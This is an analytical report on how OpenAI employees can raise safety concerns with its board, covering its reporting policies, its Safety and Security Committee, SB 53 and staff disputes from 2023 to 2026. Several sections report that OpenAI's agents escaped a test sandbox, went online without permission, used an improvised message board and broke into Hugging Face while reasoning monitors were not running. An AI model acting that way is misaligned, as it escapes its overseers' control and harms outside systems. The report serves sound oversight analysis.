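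The 2024 policy did much less for safety concerns. Investigators handled violations of law or company policy, and some kinds went directly to the board's audit committee. But the policy referred objections to company decisions, such as a product launch, to the team responsible for the decision. Grassley's letter cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date in May 2024. Under the October policy, a complaint about such a schedule could have gone to the people who set it.

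### The January 2026 version

OpenAI (2026) replaced the policy with a 13-page version on January 12, 2026, and does not appear to have published a later one. The January version covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI, so an outside evaluator working under contract would probably qualify. It covers former employees only under an appendix for European Union countries.

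The policy separates "Misconduct" from "AI Safety Concerns." Misconduct mostly means breaking a law or a company policy. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The employee doesn't need to point to a broken rule, or to a risk of more than 50 casualties as they would under SB 53.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
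| Where to raise it | A manager, HR, Legal, Security, Compliance or the Integrity Line | Ordinary discussion at work, or Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| Acknowledgment | Within two business days, as a target | No deadline |
| Who looks into it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with subject-matter experts |
| Formal investigation | Yes, if the allegation is credible | No |
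| Update to the employee | Within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | Notice that the review has ended |
| Who else may hear of it | The audit committee, depending on how serious it is | Senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the SSC, "as appropriate" |

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether its safeguards are good enough.

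OpenAI's policy does not guarantee that a director will learn of a report. The company "may" notify the audit committee of serious misconduct, and Compliance "may" escalate a safety concern. Anthropic's policy is firmer, since its board gets a quarterly update on all reports of noncompliance.

In September 2026 OpenAI started another process alongside the policy. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, described it as a new way to report safety issues internally. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presents it as a system for tracking, investigating and publicly disclosing unexpected or concerning model behavior. An engineer who catches a model misbehaving may find this process more useful than the January policy, though a complaint that a manager skipped a test presumably still belongs under that policy.

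### What a safety review tries to find out

Under the policy, a review of a safety concern is meant to determine whether "the right decision makers" have made or are making the decision with enough information. Compliance can close the matter if it concludes that they have.

Suppose an engineer reports that OpenAI is about to release a model without an adequate biological test. If the research lead doesn't know about the gap, the review should help, because Compliance can make sure that someone with authority learns about it. At Boeing, several warnings never reached anyone with authority. But if the research lead knew about the gap, consulted the Safety Advisory Group and decided to go ahead, Compliance can find that the right people made an informed decision. The review need not address the engineer's complaint that the decision was wrong.

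Few compliance officers could judge a disputed biological evaluation, so this limit on their role is reasonable, but it doesn't justify keeping the dispute from the SSC, whose job includes judging such decisions. Escalating to the Safety Advisory Group may not help if that group has already endorsed the release.

The 2026 process is still better than the 2024 one because Compliance now has to consult experts before it treats a safety concern as a settled business decision. The older policy simply referred the concern to the team in charge.

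### Which track a skipped test takes

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's own policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. The Raising Concerns Policy lists noncompliance with it as an example of an AI safety concern. But it also defines misconduct to include any violation of law, and any intentional violation of company policy, related to the safe development, testing or use of AI. The treatment of a skipped test therefore depends on why OpenAI skipped it and which document required it:

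- If a team overlooked a test that only the Preparedness Framework requires, the engineer has an AI safety concern.
- If a manager knew about the requirement and canceled the test to meet a launch date, the engineer has a report of misconduct.
- If OpenAI had also promised the test in the framework it publishes under SB 53, skipping it may be a violation of law, and so misconduct even if nobody intended it.

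OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the document that counts for SB 53. It commits OpenAI to evaluating covered models before deployment and prioritizes biological tests, so the engineer would have a fair argument for the third reading.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates critical of OpenAI's recent restructuring, points out that of the two frameworks, only the Preparedness Framework calls for stopping further development of a model that reaches a critical level of capability. If OpenAI kept developing such a model, it would not clearly violate SB 53, and an employee could report misconduct only if the breach was intentional.

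An engineer usually can't tell whether a manager acted intentionally. An investigation is meant to find that out, but someone has to choose the track before it begins, and the policy gives no test for doubtful cases. The policy is also oddly lenient about safety, since accidentally breaking the Preparedness Framework is not misconduct, although accidentally breaking the security policy may be.

An engineer who wants a formal investigation and an update within 30 days should therefore describe any evidence that the breach was deliberate and cite both the Frontier Governance Framework and the Preparedness Framework.

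### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI converted its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, agreed not to object after OpenAI made a series of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the SSC the following position:

- It is a committee of the nonprofit's board. It oversees safety and security in the development and deployment of models, both at the nonprofit and at the companies the nonprofit controls.
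- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives it an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information that the company's directors get regularly, plus anything else they get about safety.

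Delaware obtained matching commitments, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If the engineer's warning reaches the directors, they cannot properly reject a delay on the grounds that it would cost too much money. They could still decide that releasing the model sooner is better for humanity, because the mission is broad enough to support either decision.

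The memorandum is an agreement between OpenAI and the Attorney General, who can sue OpenAI in San Francisco over a breach. It gives employees no rights. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, or explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. Staff therefore can't be sure which concerns the committee is supposed to handle.

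Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the safety committee. He is entitled to attend the company's meetings, including those of its audit committee, which could help an employee whose misconduct report reaches that committee. But he sees only what the company's directors see. If Compliance reviews a safety concern and closes it without telling any of them, these rights give him no way to learn of it.

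### Delayed releases and missing staff

In May 2026, Kolter testified about the committee's record at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, he said the SSC had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that many other times it had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

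This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what management sends it. Few of the boards in the Delaware cases had a similar record before things went wrong. But the public does not know which models the SSC delayed or what worried it. There is no evidence that an employee's report prompted either delay, and the committee may have been acting on test results that came with the request for approval.

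The main criticism is that the committee lacks staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. His testimony suggests that most of the people working on safety are at the company. But he was answering a question about safety research, so it would be unfair to read it as a denial that the nonprofit has any oversight role.

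The committee having its own staff would matter to the engineer because somebody has to read reports, ask for the underlying test results and talk to the people who disagree. A part-time director who relies on the company for this work is in much the same position as a British whistleblowers' champion who reads management's monthly summary.

OpenAI may have given the committee support without announcing it, since the agreement that covers such support is also unpublished. Under the memorandum, the company must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, for free. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, so its directors have the power to fix any staff shortage at the SSC.

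They may not be very inclined to, because almost all of them are also directors of the company. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only one not on the company's board. OpenAI had promised to have a second such director by late October, but the two directors it added in July joined both boards. Not For Private Gain rightly sees this overlap as an obstacle to independent oversight. The overlap does help employees in one way, because a report shared with the company's whole board also reaches everyone on the SSC except the chair, who is entitled to receive it anyway.

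The hardest test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the incident. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the company's models. (What OpenAI's staff knew and said beforehand is a separate question.)

### Whether an employee can bypass Compliance

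The policy gives staff no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). An employee who doesn't want to go to Compliance can use the Integrity Line, but Compliance manages that too. The line allows two-way communication with anonymous employees, so Compliance can ask them for more details. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that the policy offers no appeal to the committee if Compliance decides not to escalate.

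How much this matters depends on how independent Compliance is, and OpenAI has not published enough to tell. For misconduct reports, OpenAI's policy commits it to checking for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator. The section on safety concerns includes neither that commitment nor a separate procedure for concerns about senior executives.

The engineer could email Kolter. The policy does not forbid this, and it bans retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. But its definition of retaliation refers partly to people who exercise their rights "under this policy," and the policy does not list writing to the committee as a way to raise a concern.

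SB 53 might not protect the email either. It covers reports to a person with authority over the employee, and Kolter is not a director of the company. The engineer could argue that someone who chairs a committee able to halt the engineer's project has that authority in practice. OpenAI could reply that the committee has power over models but not staff. The engineer's case would be weaker than the case for protecting a letter to one of the company's own directors, which is also untested.

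In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, but only after OpenAI had dismissed them from its safety staff.

Employee concerns could also reach the board indirectly, through California's Attorney General. The policy explicitly allows staff to use the Attorney General's hotline without telling OpenAI first. Under the memorandum, members of another committee of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet the Attorney General's office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter. The office could raise an employee's report at one of these meetings, or sooner if it thought the danger was urgent. But it has no duty to do so, and an engineer with three weeks until a release could not rely on this route.

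### Monthly updates and quarterly sharing

The Raising Concerns Policy does not commit OpenAI to the monthly updates or quarterly sharing with directors that SB 53 requires, as AIWI noted in January. Neither does the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published four months later. The framework mentions "employee escalation" only as one way to discover an incident. It commits OpenAI to presenting material changes in the framework, such as a new testing rule, to the SSC, but not to telling the committee when an employee reports that someone broke such a rule.

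OpenAI has to follow SB 53 whatever its policy says, and it may well be doing so under internal procedures. But an engineer who reads only the policy would expect a single message at the end of a safety review, and would see no reason to complain if a month passed without an update. Calling the review informal adds to the confusion, because SB 53 requires updates on the company's "investigation." A court would be unlikely to let a company avoid that duty by using a different word.

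The framework also leaves unclear which directors should get the quarterly reports. It makes a subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with SB 53. An LLC does not need a board of directors, so on a literal reading the reports might go only to a few executives. If OpenAI sends them to the public benefit corporation's board, the memorandum entitles Kolter to see them too. OpenAI could remove the doubt by promising to send the reports to that board and to the SSC.

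### Outside assessments and OpenAI's reasons

AIWI called the January policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published. AIWI had earlier sent OpenAI a critique of the 2024 version with 13 recommendations. It found that the new policy at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before the critique arrived, so it is unclear how much the critique influenced the changes.

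AIWI praised the new deadlines and the separate category for AI safety. This was slightly too generous, because the deadlines are in the part of the policy about misconduct and do not apply to the new category. AIWI also rightly praised OpenAI for opening the anonymous channel to all staff, since SB 53 requires it only for covered employees.

Its remaining objections are mostly about what happens if the relationship between OpenAI and the employee turns hostile. The policy's ban on retaliation is not legally binding beyond what statutes already require. OpenAI could claim attorney-client privilege over discussions of a report, which might keep useful evidence from an employee who sues. Outside the EU appendix, the policy does not require the employee's consent before OpenAI shares their identity with others who need to know. It also does not commit OpenAI to measuring how well the channel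 works or reporting on it to the board.

The main text of the new policy omits the 2024 ban on trying to identify anonymous reporters, a step backward that AIWI's assessment does not mention. In its place, OpenAI explains that it cannot access the metadata that would reveal who used the Integrity Line. That helps, but the explicit ban was worth keeping because a manager could probably identify a reporter without metadata if, for example, only four people knew about a skipped test.

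By October 2026, AIWI's leader was far less complimentary about the company. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the disputed dismissals of the three safety employees showed the danger of leaving AI companies to police themselves.

OpenAI gives several reasons for its design. It considers safety concerns a "high context endeavor," best discussed in the course of research and product launches by people who know the details. It chose Compliance as the additional channel because that team already runs the Integrity Line and can track each concern, find the right experts and make sure that someone considers it in time. It also expects good-faith disagreements about safety, and warns that not every review will satisfy the employee who asked for it. In its announcement of the policy, OpenAI separately defends its continuing ban on revealing trade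 secrets, partly on grounds of national security. (The Information reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections because of the risk to trade secrets.)

An informal review might bring in more concerns, and earlier, than a formal investigation. Formal investigations are meant to find someone who broke a rule, so a researcher with doubts about a test may keep quiet to avoid getting a colleague into trouble. But keeping the review informal doesn't require OpenAI to leave out a deadline or let Compliance make the final decision. OpenAI could keep it informal, finish it before the model ships, and send the SSC a short description of every safety concern that Compliance decided not to escalate.

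## OpenAI in 2023 and 2026: what happened to concerns raised by staff

In 2022 and 2023, before OpenAI had its hotline or published policy, its directors heard several serious concerns from staff in a hallway, in private conversations and by email. By 2026 OpenAI had formal channels, but two employees who thought the company was testing models without enough monitoring emailed executives instead. Nothing public shows that an independent director learned of their warning before the tests went wrong.

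### What directors learned late or by chance

In 2023 the board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI directly. By that autumn the board had six members, three of whom worked at the company: Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Helen Toner, a policy researcher, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora.

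Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the events of 2023, replied in The Economist that ChatGPT began as a research project and used a model that had already been available for months. That is a reasonable defense of the launch, but it doesn't explain why nobody told the directors about it.

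OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint panel that was supposed to approve new models before the public used them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India without the panel's approval. According to *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, OpenAI's independent directors found out only because an employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned the test at the meeting. Microsoft at first disputed that the test had bypassed the panel, but later confirmed that it had.

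The hallway conversation did what a formal channel is supposed to do, and did it faster than any formal channel is promised to. But it happened only because an employee who knew about the test ran into a director and was willing to speak. It also left no record to check later.

Hagey describes another occasion when Altman told the board that the panel had approved three new GPT-4 features. Toner asked for the paperwork, which showed that the panel had approved only one. A director who didn't know to ask for it would have had no reason to doubt Altman's summary.

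### The security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff, says he wrote a memo in 2023 arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models, and showed it to colleagues and some executives. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he also sent it to a couple of directors. He says human resources then gave him a formal warning for sending it to the directors.

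OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, giving a leak as the reason. He says he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers for comment, after removing the sensitive parts. He says the company also told him explicitly that the memo was a major reason. OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his dismissal and disputes his description of its security.

If Aschenbrenner's account is right, OpenAI punished him for telling its directors something they might well have wanted to know. Few laws would have helped him. Sarbanes-Oxley's protection did not apply because OpenAI was not a listed company. California's general whistleblower law mostly covers reports of illegal conduct, and weak security is not necessarily illegal.

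### Sutskever, Murati and the independent directors

Sutskever was a director, so he needed no channel to reach the board. But he testified in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had been waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly with Altman. Three directors had left during 2023, which changed the board's balance.

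That autumn Sutskever sent the independent directors a 52-page memo at their request. In it, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it in an email that would disappear after it was read, because he feared a leak. He did not show it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the problem go away.

Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. According to Hagey, one complaint was about GPT-4 Turbo. Altman had told Murati that the company's lawyers thought the model could skip review by the joint safety panel, but the top lawyer contradicted this when she checked with him.

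Murati has said that she did not go to the board. After The New York Times reported her role in March 2024, she said that individual directors had asked her for feedback on Altman, and that she told them only what she had already told him. Hagey reports that after Murati criticized Altman's management to his face, he brought the head of human resources to their one-on-one meetings for weeks, until she told him she did not plan to take her criticism to the board. If this is accurate, even the executive who later briefly replaced Altman did not feel free to speak to directors.

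Toner recalled that two executives gave the board screenshots and other documents in October 2023 and said they had not felt comfortable speaking earlier. The directors got this detailed evidence only after they had begun asking questions.

Relying on private conversations also had drawbacks. Sutskever conceded in his deposition that much of what he had passed on was secondhand, and that he had not checked some of it with the people involved. He said the experience had taught him that firsthand knowledge is important. An investigator could have interviewed those people before the directors acted, but anyone inside the company would have worked for Altman, and hiring someone from outside might have alerted him.

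### The reported letter about a research result

Reuters reported on November 22, 2023 that before Altman's dismissal, several researchers had written to the board about an AI discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The discovery was reportedly connected to a project called Q*, which could solve some school-level mathematics problems. Reuters' two sources said the letter was one of several factors in the dismissal. The reporters had not seen the letter and could not reach the researchers who wrote it.

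The Verge then quoted a person familiar with the matter who said the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the dismissal. No copy has since become public. The letter may have existed without reaching the directors, or Reuters' sources may have misunderstood something. The letter is weak evidence, though people often cite it as the reason for the dismissal.

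### Altman's dismissal and the later review

On November 17, 2023, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the board's removal of Altman for OpenAI and finished in March 2024. According to OpenAI's published summary, the decision followed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security or the pace of development. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

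This finding rules out the popular story that the directors had discovered a dangerous model, but it is compatible with Toner's account that the board's mistrust came partly from what Altman had told it about safety procedures. Doubt about what the chief executive says about safety reviews is a kind of safety concern, even if no particular product worries the directors.

In 2023, no law on AI developers gave these people a route to the board, and OpenAI had not yet opened its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line. It announced the hotline along with WilmerHale's findings, so the hotline is partly a result of this episode. It would have suited the employee in the hallway, but it would have been much less useful for raising concerns about Altman, because the company's own compliance team runs it.

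### Two emails about testing

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment during cybersecurity tests and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face and OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged this in a technical report the following month.

On September 29, The New York Times reported that at least two employees had emailed top executives months before the intrusion, warning that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, either to find out how capable they were or to keep them secure (also published in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). Executives answered that the tests had to go as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time.

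The Times had seen the messages, so there is little doubt that the exchange took place. The claim that OpenAI added no safeguards afterward comes from the employees. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the Times story, quotes the response of OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its research and needed to improve its safety work faster.

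OpenAI's disclosures suggest that the two employees' complaints about monitoring had merit. As Not For Private Gain notes, the company has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning did not run on the tests in question. OpenAI also concluded in its technical report that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the intrusion as unsafe. It is unclear whether the employees had asked for these particular measures, but better monitoring would probably have caught the problem.

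### Who knew what, and when

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, draws several other warnings from the technical report. Together with Not For Private Gain's account, they give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Who learned or said what |
| --- | --- |
| Months before the intrusion, exact date unknown | Two employees tell top executives that OpenAI is not monitoring tests properly. |
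| May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and other agents going online without permission. |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace it to the agents and decide that the test can continue. |
| July 4 to 7 | Agents crash an internal server. Staff repair it and resume the tests. |
| Mid-July | Hugging Face discloses an attack. OpenAI realizes, about a week after it happened, that its own models were responsible. |
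| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public. |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report, which concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. |
| September 29 | The Times reports the two employees' emails. |

The emails and the later warning signs failed to prompt action for different reasons. Executives understood the emails but decided not to act. The people who saw the warning signs in May and June did not realize how serious they were. One employee later said that related incidents had "been happening for a while," which suggests that staff had come to see them as normal.

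A better reporting channel might have helped the two employees, but it would have done little in May or June, because people don't report a strange event they think is routine. OpenAI also needs rules that require certain incidents to be escalated automatically, even if nobody is worried. OpenAI's technical report includes a plan to centralize incident response, which could meet this need if the rules extend to directors.

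### Whether the safety committee knew

In September, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) about the earlier failures to contain the models. Nothing made public since then appears to settle the question.

The public record is also silent on several related points:

- It does not name the executives who received the emails. Altman is a director, so if he was one of them, the board had a member who knew. But employees told the Times that Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved, as 杨 relates.
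- It does not show whether any of those executives passed the warning to an independent director.
- It does not show what the directors heard about the events of May, June and early July while they were happening.
- It does not show what was in the quarterly reports that SB 53 requires for officers and directors, or whether they mentioned testing at all.

OpenAI may have briefed the SSC in detail without the public knowing, because boards rarely publish their minutes. Still, the company could say when the committee first heard of the problem without revealing anything about its security. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include this date in the first annual report on its mission.

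The SSC could easily have missed the problem even if everyone followed the rules. The delays its chair has described were all to releases. The model mainly responsible for the intrusion was for internal research, and the intrusion happened during testing. The SSC also has authority over development, but it may not discuss a model that nobody has asked to release unless someone raises it.

### Which formal route covered the emails

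If the employees wrote after mid-January 2026, both SB 53 and OpenAI's current Raising Concerns Policy applied. (If they wrote in 2025, OpenAI's older policy would have sent an objection like theirs to the team in charge of the tests.)

The current policy treats an email to executives as ordinary discussion at work, so the executives probably complied with it. They heard the concern, answered it and made a decision, and they had no duty to tell the SSC.

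The employees could also have gone to the compliance team or the Integrity Line, but no reporting indicates that they did. Doing so might not have changed much, because top executives had already received the warning and made a decision, and Compliance could have closed the matter on that basis.

SB 53 might have worked better, but its duty to share reports with directors does not apply to an email sent to an executive. If the same two employees had submitted the same text through the company's anonymous channel, directors might have been entitled to read it within the quarter, provided the law covered both the employees and their concern. A quarterly report might have arrived before July, depending on when they wrote.

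The employees' choice of email is understandable. Most people who think their company is making a mistake tell the person who can fix it, and an anonymous form feels like an accusation. But the law doesn't ensure that directors see concerns raised by email. An executive who rejects a safety warning could forward it to the SSC with the reasons for refusing, but neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's policy requires this.

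### The October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety staff members around the end of September 2026, as The Wall Street Journal first reported on October 1. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside research group that examined the Hugging Face intrusion, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang was a program manager who had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

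OpenAI told the Journal that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust their work required. It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its information policies (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to the intrusion or to METR, and it has not published the specific reasons for them. An employer can have good reasons to withhold such details, including the former employees' privacy and the risk of a lawsuit.

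The three answered on October 8 with a letter to the SSC and two other advisory and oversight groups. Korbak and colleagues deny leaking to The Information, which had reported on a technique that might make OpenAI's next model harder to monitor. They believe that their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs, and they also gave individual explanations:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. The letter argues that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still working out its rules as it went along.
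- Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. He says he kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details from what he shared, and discussed the work with directors and top executives.
- Wang says she had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again.

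Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Wang accepts that she opened the message, and Korbak accepts that he dealt closely with METR. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the rules allowed these actions. Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 depended on a similar question, whether showing an edited document to outside experts was a leak or normal research. The letter asks OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups, which would benefit the company even if all three dismissals were justified.

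It is also unclear whether this was retaliation against whistleblowers. Wang wrote publicly that the message to remaining staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns. But the letter does not mention the Integrity Line, a report under SB 53 or any particular warning for which OpenAI might have punished the three. SB 53 does not protect reports to an outside group such as METR, so an employee dismissed only for talking to METR would have a weak claim under it. No retaliation claim by any of the three appears to be public.

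The one piece of evidence about board access in Balesni's account is that he was discussing safety with directors in 2026, apparently without any formal procedure, much as others had done in 2023. The letter also mentions rumors about the sharing of a "board-level memo" and says OpenAI never raised this with the letter's writers. If staff come to believe that contact with directors can lead to trouble, they will stop using the informal route, and the formal one will have to handle concerns it was not designed for.

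The dismissals, whatever the reason for them, may have discouraged other staff from speaking up. The letter describes former colleagues as afraid to speak, though this is the view of three people with a grievance. It also notes that 394 employees had signed a petition about pacing AI development, so many staff were willing to speak up before October. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) does not appear to have replied publicly.

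### California's suit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. It attributes the alleged failures to a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

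Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising close monitoring of its tests. The two employees' emails do not appear in the opening pages of the complaint, but a written warning to executives that the monitoring was inadequate, and a reply about the release schedule, would be strong evidence that the executives knew the promise was doubtful.

The state may not have obtained those messages from OpenAI before it sued. According to the complaint, the company had answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. The lawsuit gives Bonta's office stronger means of obtaining internal emails and board papers. Sabin reported in August that other state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents.

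The OpenAI Foundation, whose board the SSC belongs to, is a defendant alongside the company. This makes the court more likely to learn what the committee knew, including how many of the incidents reached it. According to the complaint, as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

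Pusateri replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office. Other developers have disclosed similar incidents, which weakens the charge that OpenAI was unusually reckless but doesn't address the claim that its own staff had warned it.

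The Florida Attorney General had already accused OpenAI in June of ignoring warnings from experts inside and outside the company. That case concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, including self-harm and violence, not the testing of unreleased models. No court has ruled on either state's allegations, and no formal whistleblower complaint about the July intrusion appears to be public.

Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and orders to change how OpenAI operates. If Bonta asks for it and wins, an order could require the company to pass employees' warnings about testing to the SSC. The two employees would gain nothing directly, because the suit concerns what OpenAI owed the public, not how it treated them.

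## The routes compared

The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about testing in 2026 used none of the formal routes to the board. Which routes an employee can use depends on where the company is incorporated, whether its shares are listed and what the employee's job is. The table compares seven routes using the eight questions.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 301 | UK champion | Delaware oversight duty | SB 53 | EU Directive | Anthropic's RSP policy | OpenAI's policy |
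| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may report? | Anyone, but only employees anonymously | Anyone | No right to report | Covered employees | The company's workers | Staff | Staff and contractors |
| About what? | Accounting and auditing | Breaches of law or firm policy, and harm to the firm | Whatever the board's system covers | Catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Breaches of the RSP | Misconduct or any AI safety concern |
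| Who gets it first? | Whoever the audit committee chooses | Whoever the firm chooses | Not specified | Whoever the company chooses | An impartial person or department | Compliance, then the RSO or another senior leader | Usually a manager or Compliance |
| Does the screener answer to the chief executive? | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Yes, in the RSO's case | Unclear |
| When do directors learn of it? | No deadline | Yearly report on the system | The board decides | Quarterly, with the disclosure itself | No requirement | Quarterly update, or promptly if substantiated and material | No guarantee |
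| Can it bypass an accused executive? | If the committee provides for it | Firms should consider conflicts | If the board provides for it | The company need not share it with them | The recipient must be impartial | A director receives reports about the RSO | No stated procedure for safety concerns |
| What does the reporter hear? | Nothing required | Feedback where feasible | Nothing required | Monthly updates | Feedback within about three months | Nothing promised | Notice that a safety review has ended |
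| Who enforces it? | The stock exchange | The FCA and PRA | Shareholders | Employees and, for small fines, the state | National authorities and courts | Nobody outside | Nobody outside |

California's SB 53 is the only law here that sets a deadline for showing directors an employee's safety report. Illinois will soon have a similar rule under its new frontier AI law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers will have to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported and give officers and directors quarterly summaries. The law firm presents these duties as going beyond SB 53, although SB 53 already contains very similar ones.

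The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and may be easier to enforce than California's. Latham & Watkins reports that the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The same act requires the channel, so a company that never opened one could probably face a penalty, which is doubtful in California. But only the attorney general can enforce the law, so an employee may not be able to sue over a missing channel.

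### One concern through every route

Suppose a large, listed developer in California has published a safety framework that requires a ten-day test of how much each new model could help someone build a biological weapon. A researcher on the evaluations team learns that the latest test ended after four days. The researcher believes the head of research approved the shorter test so that the model could launch on March 10, 2027, and reports this concern on March 11. The company is incorporated in Delaware, sells the model in Europe and last shared safety reports with its directors on March 1.

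The researcher is almost certainly a covered employee under **SB 53**, and breaking the published framework violates that law. Whoever runs the company's channel sees the report first. If the report accuses the head of research, and that person is an officer, the company doesn't have to share it with them. The other directors must receive it by June 30 on the loosest reading of "once each quarter" (111 days after the report), or by June 1 on a stricter reading. If they never receive it, no large penalty clearly applies. The researcher could ask a court to order the company to share it, but would first have to find out that the company hadn't.

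**Anthropic's policy** would send the report to the RSO or another senior leader, if this company had the policy and the RSP required the test. The board would hear of the report in the next quarterly update, whatever the investigation found. If the head of research was also the RSO, at least one director would have to receive the report. If the company told no director, it would be breaking a promise that nobody outside can enforce, though the annual outside review might reveal this.

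Under **OpenAI's policy**, the report would probably go to Compliance. If the head of research knew about the ten-day rule and broke it deliberately, the report should lead to a misconduct investigation and an update to the researcher within 30 days. Otherwise, Compliance could close the matter on the grounds that the right person had made an informed decision. In either case, the policy does not require anyone to tell a director, and it provides no remedy if no one does.

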